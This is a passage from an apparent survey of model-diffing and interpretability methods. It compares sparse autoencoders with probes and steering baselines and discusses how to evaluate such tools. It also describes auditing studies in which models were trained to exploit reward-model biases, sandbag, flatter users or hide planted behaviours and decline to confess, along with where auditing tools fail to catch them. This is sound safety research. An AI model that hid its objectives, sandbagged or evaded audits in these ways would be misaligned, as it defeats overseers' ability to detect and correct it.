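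Comparing logits works better for some kinds of difference than for others. Kempf and colleagues used the KL divergence over the 20 most likely tokens to find where the models' predictions disagreed most in the two Gemini versions' answers. They found mainly formatting habits, such as putting single or double dollar signs around formulas. Diff Mining and amplification also need the logits of the whole vocabulary, which commercial APIs seldom provide, so in practice they suit open models and developers studying their own models.

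### Differences that never reach the text

A method that examines only answers can't find a behaviour that none of its prompts bring out. More sampling won't realistically uncover a backdoor with a long random trigger and no leak, but an auditor who has the training data can look for triggers there. Jiang and colleagues used their reader on fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open chat model, and found that mathematical prompts often went with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the answer. They confirmed that Tülu had learned the phrase. It appeared most often after multi-part problems that featured a character, including some coding problems.

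Some differences between models don't change their answers. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, or one can represent something about the user that it never mentions. Kempf and colleagues think access to internals could plausibly have revealed the gender assumption, though they didn't test this.

The same limit applies to models that detect when someone is testing them. One model may refuse to blackmail anyone because it has learned not to, and another because it has detected that the situation is a test. If neither mentions the test, their answers look the same. Anthropic's steering test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could address the reason for a refusal because it intervened on the model's internals.

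## SAEs against simpler methods on a single model

Answering some questions about two models requires access to their internals, but not necessarily an SAE. Any comparison built on SAE latents inherits their faults. These faults are easier to measure on one model, where researchers can pick a concept in advance and label text that contains it.

### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The probes used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of the text. Ordinary probes used the whole activation, while SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. If latents correspond to human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should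 be less likely than an ordinary probe to learn false patterns from scarce or poor training data.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5. To avoid crediting SAEs with lucky wins, they also picked whichever method did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, and scored it on fresh examples. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods improved that score.

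With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average final score. They didn't meaningfully improve results when there were very few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Compared directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, they also didn't help when some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test text differed in kind from the training text, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

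One of these eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. In model diffing, a researcher relying on such a latent could mistake a change of language for the loss of a concept.

How often SAE probes won depended heavily on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that also used only the last token. They then gave the baselines access to every token too, through a probe that learns how much to weight each one. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, which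 means more than half of their earlier wins had come from using text that the baselines didn't.

These results don't show that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly, since an ordinary probe can learn the right direction from the labels.

### Steering and the AxBench results

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its 500 concepts for each of two layers per model came from the published labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of which featured the concept. The test examples included harder cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

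To test steering, the researchers pushed each model towards a concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A judge rated the answers from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
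| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

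The SAE scored poorly at detection mostly because its latents were badly labeled. Choosing the latent using the training examples instead of its label closed 90% of the gap to the difference of averages. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels were part of the problem, since they often describe single words and miss broader ideas. But word counts alone did almost as well as the latents chosen using the training examples. When a language model writes text to feature a concept, it tends to use words associated with that concept, so this test provides little evidence about how any method handles subtle concepts.

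Better detection didn't lead to better steering. The latents chosen with examples steered slightly worse than those chosen by label, and the probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method but steered worse than both sets of latents. A latent that tracks a difference between two models may therefore play little part in causing it, which is why OpenAI's researchers had to steer with a thousand candidates to find ten that mattered.

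Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They selected and labelled latents with a supervised method and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. That would be a large improvement on the score of 0.165, though LoRA itself was well behind prompting. Their method also requires labelled examples, so it loses the main advantage of SAEs, which is that you don't need to know the concept beforehand.

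In their October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues found many comparisons that don't isolate the dictionary's contribution. In one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a difference of averages scored 84.5 when computed from raw activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents, but the two results came from different layers. In work on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B, the improvement was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another. The survey also discusses a study in which SAE classifiers beat baselines that used only the last token. This seems to be the unfair comparison described above, but the studies also differ in other ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement. To settle such disagreements, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose giving every method the same labels, tuning effort and rule for choosing directions. The current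 evidence favours simpler methods for known concepts, but without such controlled comparisons we can't tell how much of the SAE's disadvantage comes from the dictionary itself.

### Principal components and other factorisations

An SAE factorises a table of activations, which means it approximates each row as a weighted sum of a shared set of directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older factorisation method, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. It can't find more directions than the activations have dimensions, so it can't separate concepts in superposition.

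In the running example, three concepts share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the concepts are equally common and strong, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, so PCA does not favor the three concept directions over any others. An SAE can learn all three because it is trained to find directions that explain most activations with few active latents.

On AxBench, this theoretical advantage produced only a small practical one. Wu and colleagues used the first principal component of the texts featuring each concept, which scored 0.652 for detection and 0.105 for steering, slightly below the SAE latents chosen by label. A variant that applies PCA to differences between random pairs of activations scored 0.712 and 0.127, slightly better than those latents at detection and slightly worse at steering. The comparison favours PCA somewhat, because PCA was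 fitted to text about each concept, while the SAE has to represent every concept at once.

### How many latents recur

The features an SAE learns depend on the random weights it starts training from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one of Llama 3 8B's MLPs, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and with several SAE designs, and concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to break activations down, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

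Even at equal sparsity, SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with TopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token. But BatchTopK, a similar rule, gave crosscoders far fewer false model-specific latents than the L1 penalty did. A method can therefore be stable but inaccurate, since a penalty can produce the same error every time.

One likely reason for the instability is that related concepts can be divided up in many ways. A dictionary might have one latent for mathematics or separate ones for algebra and geometry. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, also describe absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" because another latent represents both that word and its first letter.

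Sparsity encourages this. If the general and specific concepts each have strength 1 along perpendicular directions, two separate latents add 2λ to the penalty, while a single latent along their sum adds only 1.41λ. Under TopK, the single latent also uses one of the k active latents allowed instead of two. So when we compare two models, a general latent that has become inactive on some words is weak evidence that the concept has gone.

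More training data helps, but an SAE can work well long before its latents stop changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. It paired each latent with a reference latent twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. The table shows, for Gemma 2 2B, how often both pairings gave the same reference latent, and how often they did so with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

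| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, also close | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the references did, and their single latents were about as good at detecting known concepts. Yet one of their latents, for words about cancer and other diseases, was paired with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction and probing even if a second run would find different latents. Kumar's backdoor study trained its dictionaries on a twentieth of the smallest amount used here.

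These runs varied the data but not the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. If so, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite encouraging evidence that separately trained SAEs cover similar regions of activation space, even when their individual latents differ. They cite a second finding that the latents that change with the random seed carry little information and cluster in the same small subspaces each time. Comparing groups of related latents across models may therefore be safer than comparing single latents.

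### Solving for the strengths one activation at a time

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame part of the inconsistency on the encoder, which has to estimate every latent's strength in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and returns to classical sparse coding. For each activation x, it searches for the strengths a ≥ 0 that minimise

½‖x − Da‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

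where D holds the directions, and a constant that the full method also learns is left out. It then keeps the latents with strengths above zero and refits those strengths without the penalty. Finally it updates D, with an extra penalty on latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

In the running example, concept 1 at strength 2 and concept 2 at strength 1 gave the activation (1.5, 0.87), which the simple encoder read as (1.5, 0, 0). With λ at 0.1, the search returns (1.8, 0.8, 0), and refitting gives the right answer, (2, 1, 0). Different encoder weights could get this activation right, but no single set of weights would also get every activation that combines concepts 1 and 3 right. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for encoders that read overlapping features in one step.

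Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries with three seeds each on two small language models and two vision models. When they matched latents between runs, the average cosine similarity of the latents' directions was 0.84, and the average correlation of their strengths was 0.78. They report that these scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE design on each measure. Their method needs more computation than an ordinary SAE, and nobody has shown that it works on models with billions of parameters.

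Consistency alone can also be misleading. Without the extra penalty on similar latents, dictionaries for Pythia-160M scored slightly higher for consistency, but about a quarter of their latents were duplicates. In artificial data with known concepts, the more consistent methods recovered the true directions better. Nobody can directly check whether this holds on real activations. ConSDL's latents were no better than those of ordinary SAEs at detecting known concepts in the language models.

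Vafaii and colleagues report better detection from their encoder-free method than from other dictionaries. On Gemma 2 2B, after about 6 million tokens, it matched public SAEs trained on 8 billion. But they don't claim an advantage over a probe on the whole activation, so this doesn't answer Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Interpretable latents from an untrained model

A latent can be easy to describe even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on ordinary models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, overall scores were similar in several of the settings tested. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether SAEs do better than random baselines.

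A model with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for "cat" even though the model has learned nothing about cats. This fits the single-token latents that Xu and colleagues found at the very start of Pythia's training.

A fair defence of SAEs is that this counts against the scores more than against the latents, because an average over thousands of latents can hide the difference between a dictionary of single words and one that also contains abstract concepts. But then a clear label isn't evidence that training produced the latent. Better evidence would be that the latent has no counterpart in the untrained model, or that steering with it changes the output as its label predicts.

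### When a difference between dictionaries means something

Suppose two SAEs trained on the same base model with different seeds match on only 30% of their latents, so 70% fail to match even though the model hasn't changed. If an SAE trained on a fine-tuned version of the model matches 25% of the latents in a base-model SAE, the 75% mismatch doesn't show that fine-tuning changed three quarters of the model's concepts. It is only 5 percentage points larger than the mismatch between seeds, and even that difference could be chance variation between seeds.

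A difference between two models' dictionaries is therefore informative only if it is larger than the difference between two dictionaries of the same model. Paulo and Belrose's 30% match rate is within the range that Thasarathan and colleagues reported between their joint dictionary and single-model SAEs. The two studies used different models and matching rules, but variation between training runs could account for much of the mismatch that Thasarathan and colleagues found.

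The measured difference also depends on how a match is defined. In the table above, the BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens differs from its reference in 33% of its latents under one rule and 98% under the other, although both dictionaries describe the same model. Comparisons between two models and between two runs must therefore use the same rule.

Running both models through a single SAE or training a crosscoder on both avoids the matching problem. But a different seed can still change which differences appear, as it did for some latents in the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. The random-weight result also suggests that two models trained separately from scratch might yield different interpretable latents before either has been trained.

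### The case for discovery

Many defenders of SAEs accept the results on known concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues take this position in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. On this view, researchers use an SAE to find a concept that nobody had thought of, then measure it with a probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues give two relevant examples. In a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent's activations seemed inconsistent with many of the labels. On inspection, most of the sentences in question were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and rejected 25% of the original labels. In a second dataset, for testing whether a probe can tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing, a latent for punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full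 stop, and the human ones in a space.

In both cases the researchers later got the same insight from logistic regression, so they don't count either as an advantage for SAEs. But they noticed the problems through the SAE first, and it is easier to find something with a simple method once you know it is there. They also acknowledge that an SAE can split a probe's evidence into many separate concepts, while the probe gives only one direction. Still, labelled data guided the search in both examples, so neither shows an SAE finding a concept without such guidance.

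On the mislabelled sentences, the grammar latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This makes sense because the SAE learned the latent without seeing the labels, so it couldn't learn their errors. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

When the goal is to discover differences between models, SAEs should be compared with other methods that can suggest concepts, not with probes, which need a named concept. The results are mixed. OpenAI's researchers used an SAE to find the toxic persona, and a crosscoder produced a copyright latent that nobody had predicted. But average activation differences and shifts in token probabilities also revealed the subject of narrow fine-tuning, and a language model that only read the answers did about as well as an SAE pipeline.

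Instability matters less for this use, as long as the SAE finds something. If a separate experiment confirms a concept that a latent suggested, it makes little difference whether another run would have produced the same latent. Instability matters much more when an SAE finds nothing. If a concept had a 30% chance of getting its own latent in each independent run, three runs would all miss it about a third of the time.

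## How to test a method of comparing models

A method for finding unknown differences is harder to test than a probe, because nobody has a complete list of the differences it should find. Researchers can plant a difference and see whether the method finds it, or check the differences it reports in another way, but both approaches can make a weak method look good.

### True differences and false ones

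Suppose two models differ in ten known ways, and a method reports eight differences, six of which are among those ten. The method has found 60% of the known differences, and at most a quarter of its reports are false. The other two reports may be real side effects of training, like the shorter answers of the Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female.

A planted difference often has two parts, a behaviour and a trigger. Google DeepMind gave its diffing agents up to half a mark for each. One agent found that a model indented Python code differently but missed that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal, so it scored 0.5. Marking the parts separately shows which one a method is bad at finding.

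The share of planted differences that a method finds also depends on how researchers planted them. Narrow training leaves readable traces that make the task too easy, but it can also damage a model in ways that make the task harder. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models kept only 86% of the base model's score on MT-Bench, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the base model's. Retraining them with DPO repaired much of this damage. After retraining, the logit lens was more useful for working out the hidden rules, mainly in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

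In a second set of 19 models, success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. These models share three planted quirks, so they are not 19 independent cases. Still, a study that uses damaged models could underrate a tool.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues average the planted model's weights with the base model's:

W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_planted

They lower q from 1 to bring the model closer to the base model while keeping enough of the planted behaviour. They also advise against adding chat data to training by default, because it made some models worse at conversation. This conflicts with the advice from Minder, Slocum and colleagues to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. Mixing can weaken the readable trace while causing other damage, so researchers should check for both the trace and the damage.

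The simplest control for false differences is to compare a model with itself. Google DeepMind's agents and *Delta-Crosscoder* both did well on this test. A harder control is to fine-tune the same base model twice on the same data, in a different order each time, until both versions perform equally well. The method may then report real differences, since one run can learn a behavior that the other doesn't. But those differences come from chance in training, so a difference of the same size between a base model and its fine-tuned version is weak evidence about the training data.

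This would matter for Delta-Crosscoder. In one real comparison, its most extreme latent apparently scored only slightly higher than the most extreme latent in the test on identical models. Two equally good training runs might well produce such a score too.

### Predicting what happens on new prompts

An accurate description of a difference should help someone predict how the models will behave on prompts they haven't tried. Kempf and colleagues test this on held-out prompts. They also report an acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that their judge accepts on the prompts that suggested them. A low rate shows that a pipeline reports differences that don't exist, but the differences may not appear on other prompts even if the rate is high.

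Even their held-out test is lenient, because the judge reads both answers before deciding which one fits. So a hypothesis can score well without predicting which prompts will reveal the difference.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Would this change your answer?*, though for one model at a time. They collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and had an agent edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

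Another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw the original conversation and could call one of three tools up to five times: an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. For both models tested, the agent predicted no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 tuned the prompts and settings overnight.

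The tools' output usually described both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The agents couldn't steer or patch the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore evidence against reading explanations off active latents, but not against using those latents to choose what to steer. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models, which suggests that success on planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

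### Causal effect

Adding a direction to a model's activations tests whether the direction can produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the model depends on that direction for the behaviour. The two tests can give different results, as they did for the harmful-advice latent in *Delta-Crosscoder*.

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change what it writes, so the study also needs to test equally large pushes in other directions for comparison. Completely random directions are too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any particular direction, so it overlaps very little with the directions the model uses. Better controls are other latents that are active about as often as the one being tested, or the differences between random tokens' activations that Minder, Slocum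 and colleagues used.

The strength should also be realistic. If a latent's activation never exceeds 5 on ordinary text, an effect that appears only at 50 shows how the model behaves under abnormal activations, and may have little to do with how fine-tuning changed it.

### How much of the difference a method explains

A method can find a real difference that accounts for very little of the change in behaviour. One way to measure completeness is to patch the proposed difference into one model and see how much closer its predictions move to the other's:

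share explained = 1 − (KL divergence after patching) / (KL divergence before)

If patching reduces the divergence from 0.5 to 0.2, it explains 60% of the divergence. The shares explained by different parts of an activation can overlap, as they did for the Gemma crosscoder, so they may not add up to 100%.

The average can also hide the most important change. Suppose a change in style adds 0.2 to the divergence on every prompt, and a backdoor adds 5 on one prompt in a thousand. The average is then 0.205, of which the backdoor contributes 0.005. An explanation that covers the style completely but misses the backdoor scores about 98%. Researchers should report the share of divergence explained separately for any kind of prompt they worry about.

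### Whether the finding recurs

Latents vary with the random seed, so researchers should repeat the training with different seeds and count how many findings recur. If an agent compares the models, they should repeat its whole investigation. Findings that recur in most runs can still be wrong.

When comparing two kinds of dictionary, researchers also need to match their size and sparsity. Suppose a useless latent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a test by luck, and each dictionary is judged by its best latent. At least one useless latent will pass in about 33% of dictionaries with 4,000 latents and 96% of those with 32,000. Allowing more latents to be active at once also usually improves reconstruction, which could be mistaken for an advantage of the design. In one reassuring check, *Delta-Crosscoder* found similar results with a dictionary more than six times larger.

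### A useful description

A finding can be true and stable but still be useless to a developer. Kempf and colleagues give two examples. "One model uses the '|' character more often" is too narrow, and "one model produces better responses" is too vague. They trust the relative rankings from their abstraction and interestingness ratings more than the scores. Such ratings may reward a hypothesis for sounding important. A more direct test would be to give a description of the difference to someone who hasn't seen the evidence and ask them to write prompts that bring it out.

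### Gain over a simple baseline

A complicated method should do better than a simple one given the same computing time, queries to the models and tuning effort. The cleanest test compares the same agent with and without the tool, keeping its chat access to the models the same. Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining this way. Both versions of their agent could question the base and fine-tuned models, but only one received the list of tokens.

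An agent may also behave differently just because it has more to read. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the evidence from inside the model, which should remove its relevance to the case. Audit reports cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence with the real internal evidence, 9.65 with the shuffled version, and 3.87 with outputs alone. The number of citations therefore depends mostly on how much evidence an auditor receives and barely reflects its quality.

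### The hidden-objective game

Some tests cover a whole audit. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They also trained the model to hide this objective, then asked four teams who didn't know about it to find out what was wrong with the model.

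Three of the four teams succeeded. Some used SAEs, but the game can't show how much the SAEs helped. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. With only four teams and such unequal access, the result is better evidence that the data was useful than that any tool was. The teams also can't play again once they know the answer.

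Kocher and colleagues later applied Diff Mining to an open replication of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. On ordinary web text, fine-tuning had raised the probability of tokens such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the biases concerns. Several of the top tokens were versions of "AI", the theme that connects all the biases. On Spanish or multilingual text, the tokens included words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

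By their count, the tokens relate to at least a third of the 52 biases. That count is probably too high, because they matched the tokens to a list they already had, and some biases concern subjects as broad as technology and mathematics. Matching tokens from an unrelated fine-tuned model to the same list would show how many matches to expect by coincidence. Still, an auditor who saw "chocolate" and "Kotlin" among the top tokens would have something specific to ask about.

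A similar game in 2025 tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on certain tasks. Of five models, two were sandbagging and three were harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one correctly.

### AuditBench

Replacing the human teams with agents lets researchers repeat an audit hundreds of times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either answers with the confessions removed or a method called KTO, which also penalises the confessions. Combining these options gives four models for each behaviour.

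The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
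| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening is fixed, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper accounted for the difference by trying up to 100 varied prompts at once. Raw text's advantage also depends on how the researchers trained the models. With the helper, raw text succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on models trained on documents, which are themselves raw text, but gave much smaller gains on models trained on conversations.

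White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped mainly on the models trained on documents and then on answers without confessions. The average success rate on those models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The best of these tools were activation oracles and a form of steering that pushes the model towards confessing. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any of the four kinds of model.

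On KTO-trained models, white-box tools scored 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than ordinary chat on average. The best gain by any tool on the hardest models was 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool on each kind of model, differences this small could easily be chance. AuditBench is therefore better evidence that white-box tools stopped helping on harder models than that they made results worse.

SAEs did make a clear difference in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the tools with helpers succeeded in 15. The SAE's result may also overstate its usefulness, because Sheshadri and colleagues had used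 this model and 11 others to tune their tools, including the filter that decides which latents the agent sees.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Some tools produced relevant evidence when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's results. For example, one model cheats by writing its code to fit the test cases, and the SAE had latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating.

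Agents also ignored useful tools. They never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Other tools distracted them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have. Showing that a tool's output contains the right answer therefore doesn't show that an auditor would find it. An agent's failure to find the answer doesn't show that it is missing from the output either, because a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the same latents.

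AuditBench also tests auditing one model rather than comparing two. The agent couldn't query the original Llama, and the SAE tool listed the latents active in the altered model without subtracting those active in the original. Many of the latents it returned were probably unrelated to the planted behaviour. A version for model diffing would give every agent access to both models and let the SAE tool show only the latents that had changed. The closest existing test is the set of 33 narrowly trained models from the work on average activation differences, but those models are unusually easy to diagnose. Kocher and colleagues reused the agent and grading from that work.

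Sheshadri and colleagues used model diffing to check their own models. An error in the training data had caused their first KTO-trained models to often continue past their answers and write the user's next message. After correcting the data, retraining the models and rerunning the experiments, they compared three of the new models with the original Llama, using one method based on answers and one based on activations. They found no more invented user messages, but they found other side effects, such as made-up facts about the model's size.

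### What each kind of method has passed

The next table lists the most demanding test that each family of methods has passed, among those described so far. Training cost covers only training the method itself, not labelling its output or querying the models.

| Method | Access to both models | Training cost | Can architectures differ? | Output | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both models | Activations | None if a suitable SAE exists | Only with a learned map | Latents ranked by change | Ten latents each made GPT-4o misaligned when added, and reduced misalignment when subtracted |
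| Crosscoder | Activations | About 10 hours on one data-centre processor for a 2B model, plus collecting activations | Yes, with matched text | Shared and model-specific latents | Steering a party-line latent changed Qwen but hardly affected Llama |
| Diff-SAE | Activations | One dictionary | No | Latents for changes | Patching closed 88% of the KL divergence on Gemma 2 2B |
| Average activation difference | Activations | None | No | Tokens and steered answers | An agent found the training subject in 91% of narrow organisms, against 39% with chat alone |
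| Similarity score | Activations | None | Yes | One number | CKA matched 99.3% of layers across image networks |
| Singular vectors of the weight change | Weights | None | No | Directions to monitor | Flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts for eight of nine backdoored models |
| Transcoder adapter | Weights | About 380 million tokens for a 7B model | No | Latents for changed computation | Typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain from reasoning training |
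| Comparing token scores | Logits | None | Yes, with the same tokenizer | Lists of tokens | Beat average activation differences at every dilution of the training data |
| Comparing answers | Text only | None | Yes | Hypotheses in words | Found the planted persona in all 144 runs |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests measure different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes a related distinction between methods that analyse activation differences and the transcoder adapter, which learns how fine-tuning changed a computation. An adapter could reproduce that computation very well without helping anyone notice a hidden loyalty. Someone could notice the loyalty from a list of tokens, but the list wouldn't show how the model computes anything.

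If the criteria were combined into one score, people would still disagree about how to weight them, because they compare models for different purposes. Someone checking whether a model is a stolen copy wants a method that ignores small changes, as CKA does, while someone looking for a backdoor needs one that detects them. For a first check on a new release, a few false reports are acceptable, since a developer can test each one in minutes. Missed differences matter far more if the developer wants to claim that nothing dangerous has changed, and none of the tests in the table is nearly strong enough to support that claim.
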